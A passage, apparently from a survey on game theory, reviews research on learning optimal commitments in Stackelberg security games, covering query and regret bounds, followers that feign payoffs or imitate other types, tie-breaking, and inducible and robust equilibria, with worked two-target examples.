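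For general games, Peng and colleagues replaced the random trials with queries at corners. The leader keeps an overestimate of the region where each action is a best response, and tests the follower at its corners. If the follower chooses action j at every corner of the overestimate for j, then j is a best response everywhere inside it, because j's true region is convex. If the follower responds differently at some corner, the leader has found either a new action or a missing border. The number of queries no longer depends on the size of the smallest region, but it does depend on the number of corners.

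The number of corners grows polynomially if either the leader or the follower has a fixed number of actions, but it can still be very large. For a game the size of the one at Los Angeles airport, with 784 leader actions and eight follower actions, the general upper bound on the number of corners is above 10^19.

Peng and colleagues also proved that, in general, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the number of queries. In their example, the leader has m actions, and one of the follower's actions is very valuable to the leader. The follower chooses that action only if the leader spreads its probability almost evenly over one particular half of the m actions. The leader knows everything except which half this is. A query that doesn't draw the valuable action gets a reply that doesn't depend on the secret half, so each query can rule out at most one possible half. With 20 leader actions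 there are 184,756 possible halves, and with 40 there are about 138 billion.

Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, accept this limit but remove several assumptions that the corner search needed. One was that the follower breaks ties in whatever way helps the algorithm, which gives the algorithm some control over the follower. Ties are unavoidable at corners, where borders meet, so Bacchiocchi and colleagues query a commitment slightly inside the region instead. They prove that if this commitment is close enough to the corner, any best response to it is also a best response at the corner.

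They also found a flaw in how earlier algorithms chose random commitments. If a commitment lies extremely close to a border, binary search may need exponentially many steps to separate the two. Their algorithm draws commitments from a grid, which keeps the numbers short. A coarser grid makes the searches faster but increases the chance that the algorithm fails.

In the following table, m is the number of leader actions, n is the number of follower actions or targets, and δ is the probability of failure. C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m objects from m + n. In every row, the leader observes only the follower's reply.

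| Algorithm | What it assumes about the follower's payoffs | Order of the number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Letchford and colleagues | Every relevant region fills at least a share s of the space; no two borders coincide | (1/s) n log n + m n² L |
| Blum and colleagues, security games | Every non-empty region contains a ball of radius 2^−L | n^6.5 (L + log(n/εδ)) for a loss of at most ε |
| Peng and colleagues, general games | Minimum region size, no coincidences among borders, convenient tie-breaking | m n² L + n C(m + n, m) |
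| Peng and colleagues, security games | The same | n³ L |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | Payoffs of at most L bits | n² [m⁷ L log(1/δ) + C(m + n, m)], ignoring other logarithms |

### Several types with known payoffs

When the follower can be one of several types, its response may change only because a different type has arrived. What the leader can learn therefore depends on whether it observes both the follower's action and type after each round (type feedback) or only the action (action feedback).

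Much of the research assumes that the leader knows every type's payoffs and has to learn only how often each type appears. The leader can learn these frequencies even under action feedback. Letchford and colleagues suggested playing two commitments many times each, one on each side of a border where only one type changes its reply. The frequency of the replies then changes by that type's probability. In the two-target game with the original payoffs, all attacks are on A when c is just below 1/4, but only three quarters are on A when c is just above it. Only type 2 switches at this point, so its probability is 1/4.

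*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) drops the assumption that the types have fixed probabilities. An opponent picks the sequence of attackers in advance, in any order, from a list of types that the defender knows. The defender's regret is the total payoff that the best single commitment would have earned against the same sequence, minus the defender's actual total payoff.

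The defender needs to consider only commitments at, or very close to, the corners of the regions for the response profiles. In the two-target game, the two corners worth considering are c = 1/4 and c = 3/4. With coverage 3/4, the defender gets −1 against type 1 and −6 against type 2. With coverage 1/4, it gets −3 and −2. If the defender learns the attacker's type after each attack, it can total what each coverage would have earned so far and gradually shift towards the one with the higher total.

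With K types and T rounds, Balcan and colleagues bound the regret at order √(T n² K log nK) under type feedback. The bound on average regret per round shrinks towards zero, halving whenever the number of rounds quadruples. Under action feedback, their bound on total regret grows faster, as T^(2/3). *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* credits a 2025 follow-up by Balcan and others with regret of order √T. But the original paper by Balcan and colleagues shows that regret must grow in proportion to T if the list of types can be arbitrarily long, even if the defender learns each attacker's type.

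*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* returns to the setting where follower types are drawn with fixed but unknown probabilities. For a single follower, its algorithms achieve regret of order √(min{m, K} T) under type feedback and at most K√T under action feedback, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also proves that no algorithm can do better than order √T.

The two-target game shows where the square root comes from. The better of the two corners is 3/4 if type 1's probability is above 2/3, and 1/4 if it is below. If the true probability differs from 2/3 by a small amount d, the wrong corner gives the defender 6d less per round, and the defender needs about 1/d² rounds to tell which corner is wrong. Its total loss over those rounds can therefore be of order 1/d, which is of order √T when T is about 1/d².

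### Unknown payoffs under action feedback

When the leader knows the payoffs, a lack of information about the follower's types slows learning but does not prevent it. Bollini and colleagues found that this lack of information makes a much larger difference when the leader knows neither the payoffs nor the probabilities.

Their proof uses a leader with three actions, whose possible commitments form a triangle, and three equally likely follower types. Each type has four actions, one of which gives the leader 1 while the others give it 0. The leader has to find a much smaller triangle inside the first, where all three types choose the action that gives the leader 1.

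Outside the small triangle, each type chooses one of its three bad actions. The three types have the same payoffs except that the names of the bad actions are rotated, so at any given commitment each type chooses a different one. The leader therefore sees each bad action one time in three at every commitment outside the triangle. It cannot tell from the replies whether it is getting closer to the triangle, even if it repeats a commitment.

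If the small triangle's sides are 1/1,024 as long as the large one's, the small triangle could be in any of 1,048,576 places. Each query can test at most six of these, at a point where small triangles meet. After about 43,700 rounds, there is still at least a 75 per cent chance that the leader has not found the small triangle and has lost 1 in every round.

Halving the side of the small triangle quadruples the number of places and requires only a fixed number of extra bits in the follower's payoffs. Bollini and colleagues state that the resulting regret is of order 2^(2L) for payoffs of L bits, which would be about 2^64 for 32-bit payoffs. In their proof, however, the payoffs need more bits than the grid by a constant factor, so the exponent is proportional to L but may be smaller than 2L.

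Bollini and colleagues prove that, under action feedback, a leader may need exponentially many rounds to find the best commitment. They conclude that regret that grows more slowly than T is unattainable. This is slightly stronger than what they prove, although needing exponentially many rounds is just as bad in practice. For any fixed L, there are only finitely many possible payoff tables, so only finitely many commitments could be optimal, and a leader with enough time could try them all and keep the best.

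It also leaves open whether security games are equally hard. The rotated names make some types' payoffs from an action depend on the probability of an unrelated leader action, as if an attacker at one gate cared about the guard at another. In the two-target game, each type switches from A to B only once as coverage of A rises. The share of attacks on A is 1 up to c = 1/4, then 3/4 up to c = 3/4, and then 0. A defender who sees only the attacks can find both drops by repeated trials, which reveals the switching points and the prior.

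### Unknown payoffs under type feedback

If the leader learns the follower's type after each round, it can track each type's responses separately. In the hidden-triangle game, a single type's bad action depends on where the commitment lies relative to the small triangle, so the leader can use binary search again.

In 2009, Letchford and colleagues described a version of this in which the leader queries a particular type by repeating a commitment until that type appears. Each query of a type that appears once in a thousand rounds takes about a thousand rounds, so the time needed depends on the rarest type. The method also doesn't account for what the leader loses while it learns.

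The algorithm by Bollini and colleagues controls these losses. It starts with a large permitted error ε and repeats four steps:

1. **Estimate the types.** The leader plays any commitment it has not yet ruled out for about 1/ε² rounds and counts how often each type appears. It keeps the types whose estimated probability is at least 2ε, and ignores rarer ones for now.
2. **Learn the regions.** For each newly kept type, it finds the best-response regions with the method of Bacchiocchi and colleagues. A query takes about 1/ε rounds, since every kept type has a probability of at least ε.
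3. **Prune the commitments.** It estimates its payoff from each remaining commitment and discards those that are clearly worse than the best one.
4. **Halve ε** and start again with the commitments that are left.

In the two-target game, the defender's optimal payoff is −2.25, at coverage c = 3/4. Suppose the defender has learned both switching points and can discard every commitment whose payoff is more than 0.5 below the optimum. Only coverages from 1/4 to 3/4 remain, so the defender no longer tries coverages above 3/4, where both types attack B. When the margin falls to 0.25, the lower end of the range rises to 1/2, and at 0.125 it rises to 5/8.

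Rare types don't slow the algorithm down much, because it ignores a type until ε is small enough for that type to matter. During the stage when the permitted error is ε, each round adds regret at most proportional to ε. The stage lasts about 1/ε² rounds, plus a smaller number for learning the regions, so it adds regret of order 1/ε. This amount doubles each time ε halves, so the last stage dominates. Since ε can reach about 1/√T within T rounds, the total regret is of order √T.

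This is the same growth rate as for a leader who knows every type's payoffs. Learning them adds only a term that grows with the square of log T. The bound still depends heavily on the number of leader actions, as the result of Peng and colleagues implies, and it is polynomial in the other quantities only if this number is fixed.

The guarantee also takes many rounds to become useful. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the commitments that survive pruning are within 14Kε of the optimum. With two types, this bound is uninformative until ε is below 1/28, because no two payoffs can differ by more than 1. A leader that starts at ε = 1/2 and accepts a 1 per cent chance of error at each stage needs about 4,100 rounds to reach that point, counting only the rounds used to estimate the types' probabilities. The algorithm may do better than its guarantee, but Bollini and colleagues don't prove that it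 does.

### Followers who make mistakes

An attacker who always chooses its best target reveals that it values the others less, but not how much less. Repeating the same commitment produces the same attack, so the leader learns nothing more. If the attacker sometimes errs, it will eventually attack every target, and how often it attacks each one shows how it compares them.

Suppose type 1 follows the quantal-response rule from the previous section with λ = 1, and gains 3 at an unguarded A and 1 at an unguarded B. If q_A and q_B are the probabilities of the two attacks, then

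log(q_A / q_B) = 3(1 − c) − c = 3 − 4c.

At c = 1/4 it attacks A about 88 per cent of the time, so the logarithm is 2. At c = 1/2 it attacks A about 73 per cent of the time, so the logarithm is 1. The defender knows that the formula is a straight line in c, so it can extend the line through these two points and find that it reaches zero at c = 3/4. This is the switching point of an attacker with the same payoffs who makes no mistakes. Such an attacker would have chosen A both times, and the defender would have learned only that the switching point is 1/2 or higher.

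Peng and colleagues describe a general result of this kind from 2016, in which Haghtalab and others show that three sufficiently different commitments are enough to learn the payoffs of an attacker who errs in this way, as long as the defender observes a polynomial number of replies to them. The hidden-half example shows why mistakes help in large games. A follower who makes mistakes will sometimes choose the valuable action even when the leader is far from the right commitment, so the leader can learn that the action is attractive without finding the right half.

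In small games, however, exact replies can be more informative. After 1,000 attacks at each of the two coverages above, the defender's estimate of the switching point would typically be off by about 0.04. Binary search against an attacker who makes no mistakes gets closer in five queries. Attack frequencies are also useful only if the defender has the right model of the attacker's mistakes. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* disputes the assumption that enough data from the first few rounds will produce a reliable model.

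Sengupta and Kambhampati's Bayesian strong Stackelberg Q-learning (2020) learns a commitment by playing against simulated attackers of several types. These attackers can supply as many responses as the defender wants, but someone must first give them payoffs so that they can choose a best response. The defender therefore learns a commitment suited to the simulator's payoffs. Real attackers' payoffs may differ, so simulation can't replace observations of them.

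### Which attacks are frequent enough

Letchford and colleagues admit that it is debatable whether their approach is practical for security, because the losses during learning may be too high. Blum and colleagues call the approach questionable against terrorists but reasonable against smugglers. They also see an advantage over the cautious methods of the previous section, which give up some payoff to prepare for a range of attackers.

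In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, one reviewer asked how often such games take place and whether attackers' payoffs stay the same long enough to be learned. Blum and colleagues replied that they had in mind routine security tasks, in which a single attack does little damage. They argued that individual smugglers come and go, but smugglers as a group have stable preferences, which depend partly on the layout of the site. They gave the US Coast Guard and the Los Angeles airport police as examples of organisations that face such attackers. The reviewer also suggested measuring regret instead of only the quality of the final commitment. *Commitment Without Regrets*, which Blum and colleagues wrote with a fourth author, did this a year later.

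When an attack can do great harm, a defender may do better not to learn the attacker's payoffs at all. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) gives an example with one guard, two targets and a single attacker who attacks repeatedly. The attacker is equally likely to be either of two types. One type gains 2 from target 1 and 1 from target 2, and the other gains 1 from either target. The defender loses 1 if an attack on target 2 succeeds and much more, say 1,000, if an attack on target 1 succeeds.

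If the defender covers target 1 two-thirds of the time, both types attack target 2 and the defender loses 0.67 per round. If it knew it faced the second type, it could cover each target half the time and lose 0.5. To find out which type it faces, it must lower the coverage of target 1 below two-thirds for one round. If the attacker turns out to be the first type, the defender loses at least 333 in that round. Learning the type is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker will come back about 2,000 times.

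Rare attacks also make it hard to justify assuming that the attacker knows the commitment. A defender who is learning changes its commitment after every query instead of keeping it for months, and the attacker must observe each new commitment before responding. If each observation takes a month, the roughly 5,000 queries for eight targets would take more than 400 years. An attacker who has not yet noticed a change responds to the old commitment, which leads the defender to the wrong conclusion about a border.

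Even frequent replies are useful only if they reflect the attacker's true payoffs. Letchford and colleagues assume that each round brings a new follower, or that the follower cares only about the current round. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that an attacker who expects to return has a reason to choose a worse target now if this leads the defender to guard the wrong places later.

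## Followers that feign other preferences or break ties against the leader (2019 to 2026)

A defender who learns from an attacker's replies treats each reply as evidence of the attacker's payoffs. An attacker who knows this can mislead the defender by replying as if it had different payoffs. In security games, the attacker's best lie usually leads the defender to the maximin commitment, which the defender could have computed without learning anything about the attacker.

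### Feigning a switching point

Suppose type 1 is the only attacker in the two-target game. It gains 3 from an unguarded A and 1 from an unguarded B, so it switches from A to B at coverage c = 3/4. If it replies honestly, the defender learns the switching point and commits to c = 3/4. Type 1 then attacks A and gets 0.75, and the defender gets −1.

Type 1 would do better if the defender guarded A less. It can cause this by imitating an attacker with a lower switching point s, which means attacking B whenever c is above s. The defender then believes it can either keep the attacker at A with c = s, for a payoff of −4(1 − s), or push it to B at the same coverage, for −8s. Keeping the attacker at A is better for the defender if s is above 1/3.

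| Feigned switching point | Defender's commitment | Target attacked | Type 1's true payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (honest) | 0.75 | A | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | A | 1.20 | −1.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 1.50 | −2.00 |
| 0.34 | 0.34 | A | 1.98 | −2.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | B | 0.30 | −2.40 |

Type 1's best lie is to feign a switching point just above 1/3, which gives it about 2 and the defender about −2.67. If type 1 feigns a point below 1/3, the defender steers it to B, where it gains little.

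Once the defender has settled on c ≈ 1/3, type 1 loses nothing by lying, because A is its best target at that coverage. The lie lowers its payoff only during the learning, when it sometimes has to attack B although it would rather attack A. Even so, in a six-query binary search like the one described earlier, an attacker who feigns a switching point of 0.34 collects 7.55 in total, while an honest type 1 collects at most 5.95. The false replies make the defender try lower coverages of A, and type 1 gains more from those queries than it loses on the others.

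### Why the best lie leads to the maximin commitment

An attacker with a switching point of 1/3 gains twice as much from B as from A. The defender also loses twice as much at B, so type 1 is pretending that the game is zero-sum. Gan, Guo and colleagues proved in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that this happens in security games generally, if each guard can cover any single target. The attacker always has an optimal lie that makes the defender play a maximin commitment.

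The proof uses the defender's maximin value to limit what the attacker can gain by lying. Whatever payoffs the attacker feigns, the defender could still choose the maximin commitment, which guarantees that value against every reply, so its optimal commitment against the feigned payoffs must be worth at least as much. In a security game, the attacked target must therefore have enough coverage to give the defender its maximin value. In the two-target game, A must have coverage of at least 1/3 if it is attacked, so type 1 can never get more than 3 × 2/3 = 2. An attacker who feigns the right payoffs reaches this limit at its favourite target.

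If the maximin commitment leaves no target completely unguarded or completely safe, every optimal lie leads the defender to it. Gan, Guo and colleagues expect most games to meet this condition, since a defender rarely has enough guards to make any target completely safe and rarely considers a target worthless. One optimal lie is then to claim payoffs opposite to the defender's. A defender would easily believe this claim, because attackers often do want the outcomes that defenders want to avoid.

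The limit holds only if the attacker keeps behaving according to the preferences it feigns. Suppose that type 2, which gains 1 from A and 3 from B, is the only attacker. If it has to maintain its lie, it does best by feigning a switching point just below 1/3, which gives it about 1 per round instead of the 0.75 it gets by being honest. But it could pretend to care only about A until the defender guards A permanently, and then attack B, gaining 3 and costing the defender 8. Gan, Guo and colleagues leave such reversals out of their model because the defender would notice the deception and the interaction would become more complicated. Leaving them out is reasonable if the attacker is a smuggler who returns every week, but not if it needs to succeed only once.

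### Imitating another type on the list

If the defender knows that only a few attacker types exist, replies that fit none of them would reveal that the attacker is feigning its payoffs. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies followers who can only imitate another type on a list that both sides know. The leader has a prior over these types, learns which type the follower appears to be, and then plays a commitment chosen for that type.

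In their main example, a ranger patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher enters one of them. The poacher's payoffs depend on black-market prices, which make the poacher type A or type B with equal probability. Each cell lists the payoffs of the ranger, type A and type B, in that order.

| | Poacher enters area 1 | Poacher enters area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranger patrols area 1** | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
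| **Ranger patrols area 2** | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

Against type A, the ranger's best commitment is to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. Type A is then indifferent and enters area 1, which gives it 0 and the ranger 1/2. Against type B, the best commitment is to patrol each area half the time, and the ranger gets 0. If type A imitates type B, the ranger patrols area 1 only half the time, and type A's payoff from entering it rises from 0 to 1. The ranger then gets 0 from both types.

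The ranger can stop this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more. A poacher who appears to be type B is indifferent between the areas at 50 per cent coverage, so the extra patrol makes that poacher enter area 2 and lowers the ranger's payoff against type B only from 0 to −0.005. A type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must now also enter area 2, where it expects a loss, so it prefers to be honest. The ranger's average payoff is then 0.2475. The best single commitment for both types, which is the solution of the ordinary Bayesian game, yields 0.

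When followers can imitate other types, the leader may want a follower to break a tie against the leader. Breaking ties in the leader's favour is optimal against each type separately, but it can make that type more attractive to imitate.

### Menus of commitments

Gan, Xu and colleagues call the ranger's plan a policy. For each type the follower might appear to be, the policy lists a mixed strategy for the leader and one of that type's best responses. The follower knows the policy and imitates whichever type gives it the highest true payoff. A policy with the same mixed strategy for every type gives no type of follower a reason to lie, so the best policy is always at least as good for the leader as the Bayesian strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

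A menu cannot always remove every reason to lie. In the two-target game, the defender would choose c = 3/4 for type 1 and c = 1/4 for type 2, and neither type gains by imitating the other. Now add a rare type Z that gains 1 from A and 2 from B. The defender's best commitment against Z is c = 1/3, where Z is indifferent. The defender gets −2.67 from Z at either target, so it might not care which one Z attacks. But this choice decides which of the other types will imitate Z:

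| Situation | Payoff against type 1 | Payoff against type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types are honest | −1 | −2 | −1.25 |
| Menu has Z attack A | −2.67 (imitates Z) | −2 | −2.50 |
| Menu has Z attack B | −1 | −2.67 (imitates Z) | −1.42 |
| One commitment for all, c = 3/4 | −1 | −6 | −2.25 |

A defender who breaks Z's tie carelessly can get −2.50, which is less than it would get without trying to tell the types apart.

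Deception makes the best menu hard to compute because the menu's entries affect each other. Without it, the leader could quickly compute the best commitment for each type separately. Gan, Xu and colleagues proved that, with L types, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of the optimum much better than 1/L unless P = NP, even if the follower has only three actions. As with single commitments, optimizing for each type alone and keeping the best result achieves 1/L.

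Their proof again uses independent sets in a graph. In the version where the menu must make honesty optimal for every follower type, each vertex has its own type. The leader earns something from a type only by playing an action reserved for that type's vertex, which gives the types at neighbouring vertices an incentive to imitate that type. The vertices whose types earn the leader something therefore form an independent set.

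The problem becomes easy if the menu must give no type a reason to lie and the leader can also randomize over its entries. Gan, Xu and colleagues showed that a single linear programme then finds the best menu. In one example, a defender protects two areas against three equally likely types. The first type has payoffs opposite to the defender's, and each of the others wants to imitate it if the menu sends it to one particular area. Any fixed entry for the first type gives one of the others a reason to imitate it, so the defender gets at most 1/3. If the defender tosses a coin to decide which area the first type is to attack, neither of the others gains by imitating it, and the defender gets 2/3. If the menu may leave some types with a reason to lie, the problem is as hard to approximate as before.

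### How much deception costs in practice

In the worst case, a leader that ignores imitation can lose almost everything. But in most of the random games that Gan, Xu and colleagues generated, a leader that naively believed the follower did nearly as well as against an honest one. The loss grew with the number of types and was clearer when some types had interests much more opposed to the leader's than others.

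The average loss is small partly because some lies help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The leader does not commit to cooperation, because the follower would defect. If the follower successfully pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the leader commits to it and both players gain.

Attackers and defenders have less in common, so such lies should be rarer in security games. Gan, Guo and colleagues found that the loss was small in these games too when the list contained randomly drawn types. The loss became large when they added the type whose payoffs are opposite to the defender's, because every other type then wanted to imitate it. The risk of a large loss therefore depends on whether the defender considers a fully hostile attacker possible, as most defenders would.

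They compared policies by the ratio of what the defender gets from a type to what it would have got had that type been honest. A policy's score is its lowest ratio over all types, with payoffs shifted so that none is negative. They rejected the more obvious measure, the defender's worst payoff, because no policy could score higher on it than believing every lie. Believing every lie already guarantees the maximin value, and no policy gets more than that from the fully hostile type.

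The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy with the best score in security games, though not in general games. The algorithm checks whether the defender can secure a given ratio, such as 0.9, against every type. It takes the types in order, starting with the one that would give the defender the most if it were honest. For each type, it finds the lowest coverage of every target that still secures the ratio and gives no earlier type a reason to imitate this one. A binary search then finds the highest ratio that works. In many of the games that included the fully hostile type, this policy recovered nearly all of the defender's honest payoff.

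The algorithm needs a finite list of types. For a defender without one, Gan, Guo and colleagues suggest choosing at random which of the tied targets to steer the attacker towards, with higher probabilities for targets that are better for the defender. An honest attacker is indifferent between these targets, but a liar can no longer rely on being sent to the one it wants. This helped in their experiments, though less than the optimal policy. It would not be enough in the two-target game. If the defender tossed a coin to choose Z's target, type 1 would expect about 1.17 from imitating Z, which is still more than the 0.75 it gets by being honest.

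### Why an attacker might break ties against the defender

Breaking a tie against the defender can be a very mild form of feigning. Suppose type 1 is the only attacker and has a reputation for attacking B whenever it is indifferent. The defender then has to keep c below 3/4. If the defender chooses c = 0.74, type 1 gets 0.78 instead of 0.75. Type 1 gains from this reputation even if it doesn't care about the defender's losses.

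The usual answer, that the defender loses very little by making such a small adjustment, assumes that the adjustment is possible. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) showed in *Inducible Equilibrium for Security Games* that restrictions on the guards' schedules can prevent it, and developed the argument in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*.

### Schedules that block the favourable reply

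Their example has four targets and one guard. The defender gets 0 if the guard is at the attacked target. The other payoffs are:

| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, unguarded target | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker, guarded target | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Defender, unguarded target | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |

The guard has four possible routes. The first covers t1 and t2, the second only t3, the third only t4, and the fourth covers t2, t3 and t4.

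In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the guard takes each of the first three routes a third of the time. Every target then has coverage 1/3 and gives the attacker an expected payoff of 0. Under the favourable tie rule, the attacker chooses t2, where the defender gets −1/3.

The defender cannot make the attacker strictly prefer t2. To make t1 less attractive than t2, the guard must take the first route more than a third of the time, but making t3 and t4 less attractive than t2 leaves less than a third of the time for that route. Small changes to the equilibrium schedule can at best steer the attacker to t1, where the defender gets about −2/3.

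A quite different schedule does better than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, from which the defender expects −1/3 but gets −2/3. If the guard takes the first and fourth routes half the time each, t2 is always safe and the attacker is indifferent among the other three targets. If the guard takes the first route slightly less often, the attacker prefers t1 and the defender gets almost −1/2.

Guo and colleagues therefore propose the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. They call a target inducible if some commitment makes it the attacker's only best response. The attacker still breaks ties in the defender's favour, but only among inducible targets. If two targets always have the same coverage and the same payoffs for the attacker, the defender assumes the attacker will choose the one that is worse for the defender. This equilibrium always exists, and the defender can get arbitrarily close to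 its value however the attacker breaks ties.

Computing it takes little extra work. For each target t, the defender solves a linear programme:

maximize g

subject to U(x, t) ≥ U(x, s) + g for every other target s,

where x is a mixed strategy and U is the attacker's expected payoff. The target is inducible if the largest possible g is above zero. The defender then removes the other targets and computes an ordinary strong Stackelberg equilibrium. If guards can skip any target on their route, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium in which the attacked target has some coverage is also inducible, because the defender can lower the coverage of that target alone.

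Guo and colleagues tested random games with 400 to 800 targets and three to five guards. Depending on the settings, the defender's payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium was higher than the defender could secure in 18 to 38 per cent of games. In 4 to 14 per cent, another commitment would have secured more than the equilibrium commitment did.

These shares probably overstate the problem for finely measured payoffs. In the four-target example, if the attacker gained 1.01 instead of 1 from an unguarded t2, it would strictly prefer t2 at the original schedule. If it gained 0.99, it would never choose t2, and the equilibrium value would not be −1/3. The problem arises only when routes are restricted and payoffs coincide exactly, and Guo and colleagues made coincidences common by drawing payoffs from whole numbers between −5 and 5. Gan, Xu and colleagues, who drew payoffs from a continuous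 range in general games, could almost always give the follower a strict preference. But security experts who rate targets on a short scale will also produce coincidences, and a defender should not rely on a preference that depends on the difference between 1 and 1.01.

### The robust Stackelberg equilibrium

A cautious leader can require the follower's preference to exceed some margin δ. Gan, Han and colleagues turn this into an equilibrium concept. They define the follower's nearly best replies to a commitment x as

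BR_δ(x) = { j : u(x, j) > max_k u(x, k) − δ },

where u is the follower's expected payoff. The robust Stackelberg equilibrium is the commitment that solves

maximize over x the minimum of v(x, j) over all j in BR_δ(x),

where v is the leader's expected payoff. It resembles COBRA, the earlier method that prepares for the worst reply within a margin, but the strict inequality makes a difference. Suppose type 1 is the only attacker in the two-target game and δ = 0.2. At c = 0.7, A gives it 0.9 and B gives it 0.7, so B falls short by exactly 0.2. Under the strict inequality, B doesn't count as nearly best, and the defender gets −1.2. If B did count, the defender would have to stay below 0.7 and could never reach the best value, as in the weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

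With the strict inequality, an equilibrium exists in every game for every positive δ. A reply that is less than δ worse than the best reply at x is also less than δ worse at all commitments close enough to x. Near x, the leader must therefore prepare for all the replies it faces at x, and possibly others. This means its guaranteed payoff can jump up at x but not down, and a function with this property always reaches its maximum on a closed and bounded set, such as the set of commitments.

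As δ grows, the leader's payoff falls from the strong Stackelberg value towards the maximin value. How fast it falls depends on the inducibility gap, Δ, defined by Gan, Han and colleagues. Δ is the largest margin by which the leader can make the follower prefer any given action to all others, using a different commitment for each action. If type 1 is the only attacker, the defender can make it prefer A by 3 by never guarding A, but can make it prefer B by only 1, so Δ is 1. If the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most δ/Δ for any δ below Δ. Beyond Δ, its payoff can drop suddenly. In the two-target game, the defender loses exactly δ, much less than the bound allows, until its payoff reaches the maximin value.

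Neither the strong Stackelberg commitment nor the maximin commitment is a safe substitute for the robust one. In one example with payoffs between 0 and 1, both fall at least 1/4 short of the robust optimum.

This protection makes the computation much harder. Instead of solving one linear programme per follower action, the leader has to consider every set of actions that might be nearly best at the same time, and n actions have 2^n subsets. Computing even a close approximation is NP-hard. For rougher approximations, Gan, Han and colleagues give a method whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential function.

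### Pure or unstable

The examples so far could give the impression that harmful ties are unusual. Bulinski and colleagues proved in June 2026 that they are the normal case whenever the leader's best commitment is random. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that gives the leader less. If both players' payoffs come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, and one of two things is true:

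- It is pure, meaning that the leader always plays the same action, and it is stable.
- It is mixed and unstable.

The proof uses the fact that the optimum lies at a corner of a best-response region. If this corner were a mixed strategy to which the follower had only one best response, the leader could move slightly in two opposite directions without changing the follower's reply. The point would then lie in the middle of a line segment within the region, so it could not be a corner. At a mixed optimum, the follower must therefore be indifferent between at least two actions. The leader's payoffs from these actions depend on different random numbers and have zero probability of being equal, so one of the tied replies is worse for the leader than the other. At a pure commitment, a tie would require two of the follower's payoffs in the same row to be equal, which also has probability zero.

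Only the last step relies on the follower's payoffs being random. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and only the leader's are random, a mixed optimum is still unstable, but a pure optimum may be unstable too. Zero-sum games, where ties never hurt the leader, are an exception to the theorem.

Bulinski and colleagues' theorem is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that the leader's optimistic and pessimistic values are the same in almost all games, as the two-target game with both types shows. The commitment c = 3/4 is unstable because an unfavourable tie-break there lowers the defender's payoff from −2.25 to −6. It is the only commitment nearby where a tie can hurt the defender, who can choose c = 0.7499 and get −2.2501 however type 1 breaks ties. Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem is about the payoff the leader can approach, which is −2.25 under either tie-breaking rule, while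 Bulinski and colleagues' theorem is about the commitment that would reach that payoff exactly.

The harm from an unfavourable tie is also rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are uniformly distributed between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is mixed and an unfavourable tie lowers the leader's payoff by at most g is no more than a constant times g/W. Security games are mostly about finding good ways to randomize, so defenders should expect to be in the unstable case.

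The theorem covers a follower with a single payoff function, so the two-target game with two types illustrates the theorem but is not an instance of it. The main step of the proof seems to work with several types, because at least one type must still be indifferent at a mixed corner, but Bulinski and colleagues do not prove this extension. The theorem is also about almost all payoff tables, so it may not apply to those of security games, which repeat the same few numbers for each target.

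### What a safety margin costs

In the two-target game, shifting from c = 0.75 to 0.74 lowers the defender's payoff by 0.01, while an unfavourable tie-break lowers it by 3.75. The shift is therefore worthwhile if the defender thinks the chance that type 1 will break the tie against the defender is more than about 1 in 375.

Gan, Xu and colleagues measured how much payoff the leader loses when a menu designed against imitation must make the follower prefer both the intended action and the intended report by a fixed margin. In random games with payoffs between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.001 caused no noticeable loss, and a margin of 0.01 reduced the leader's payoff by 2 or 3 per cent. At 0.1, the loss was between 21 and 39 per cent, and in a few games no menu could create the margin. A defender can thus protect itself against ties with almost no loss, but gives up more payoff to protect against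 larger mistakes in its payoff estimates.

A margin does not protect the defender against an attacker who feigns its payoffs, because the defender subtracts the margin from the feigned switching point. If type 1 is the only attacker and pretends to switch at 0.34, a defender who subtracts 0.01 commits to c = 0.33, and type 1 gets 2.01 instead of 1.98.
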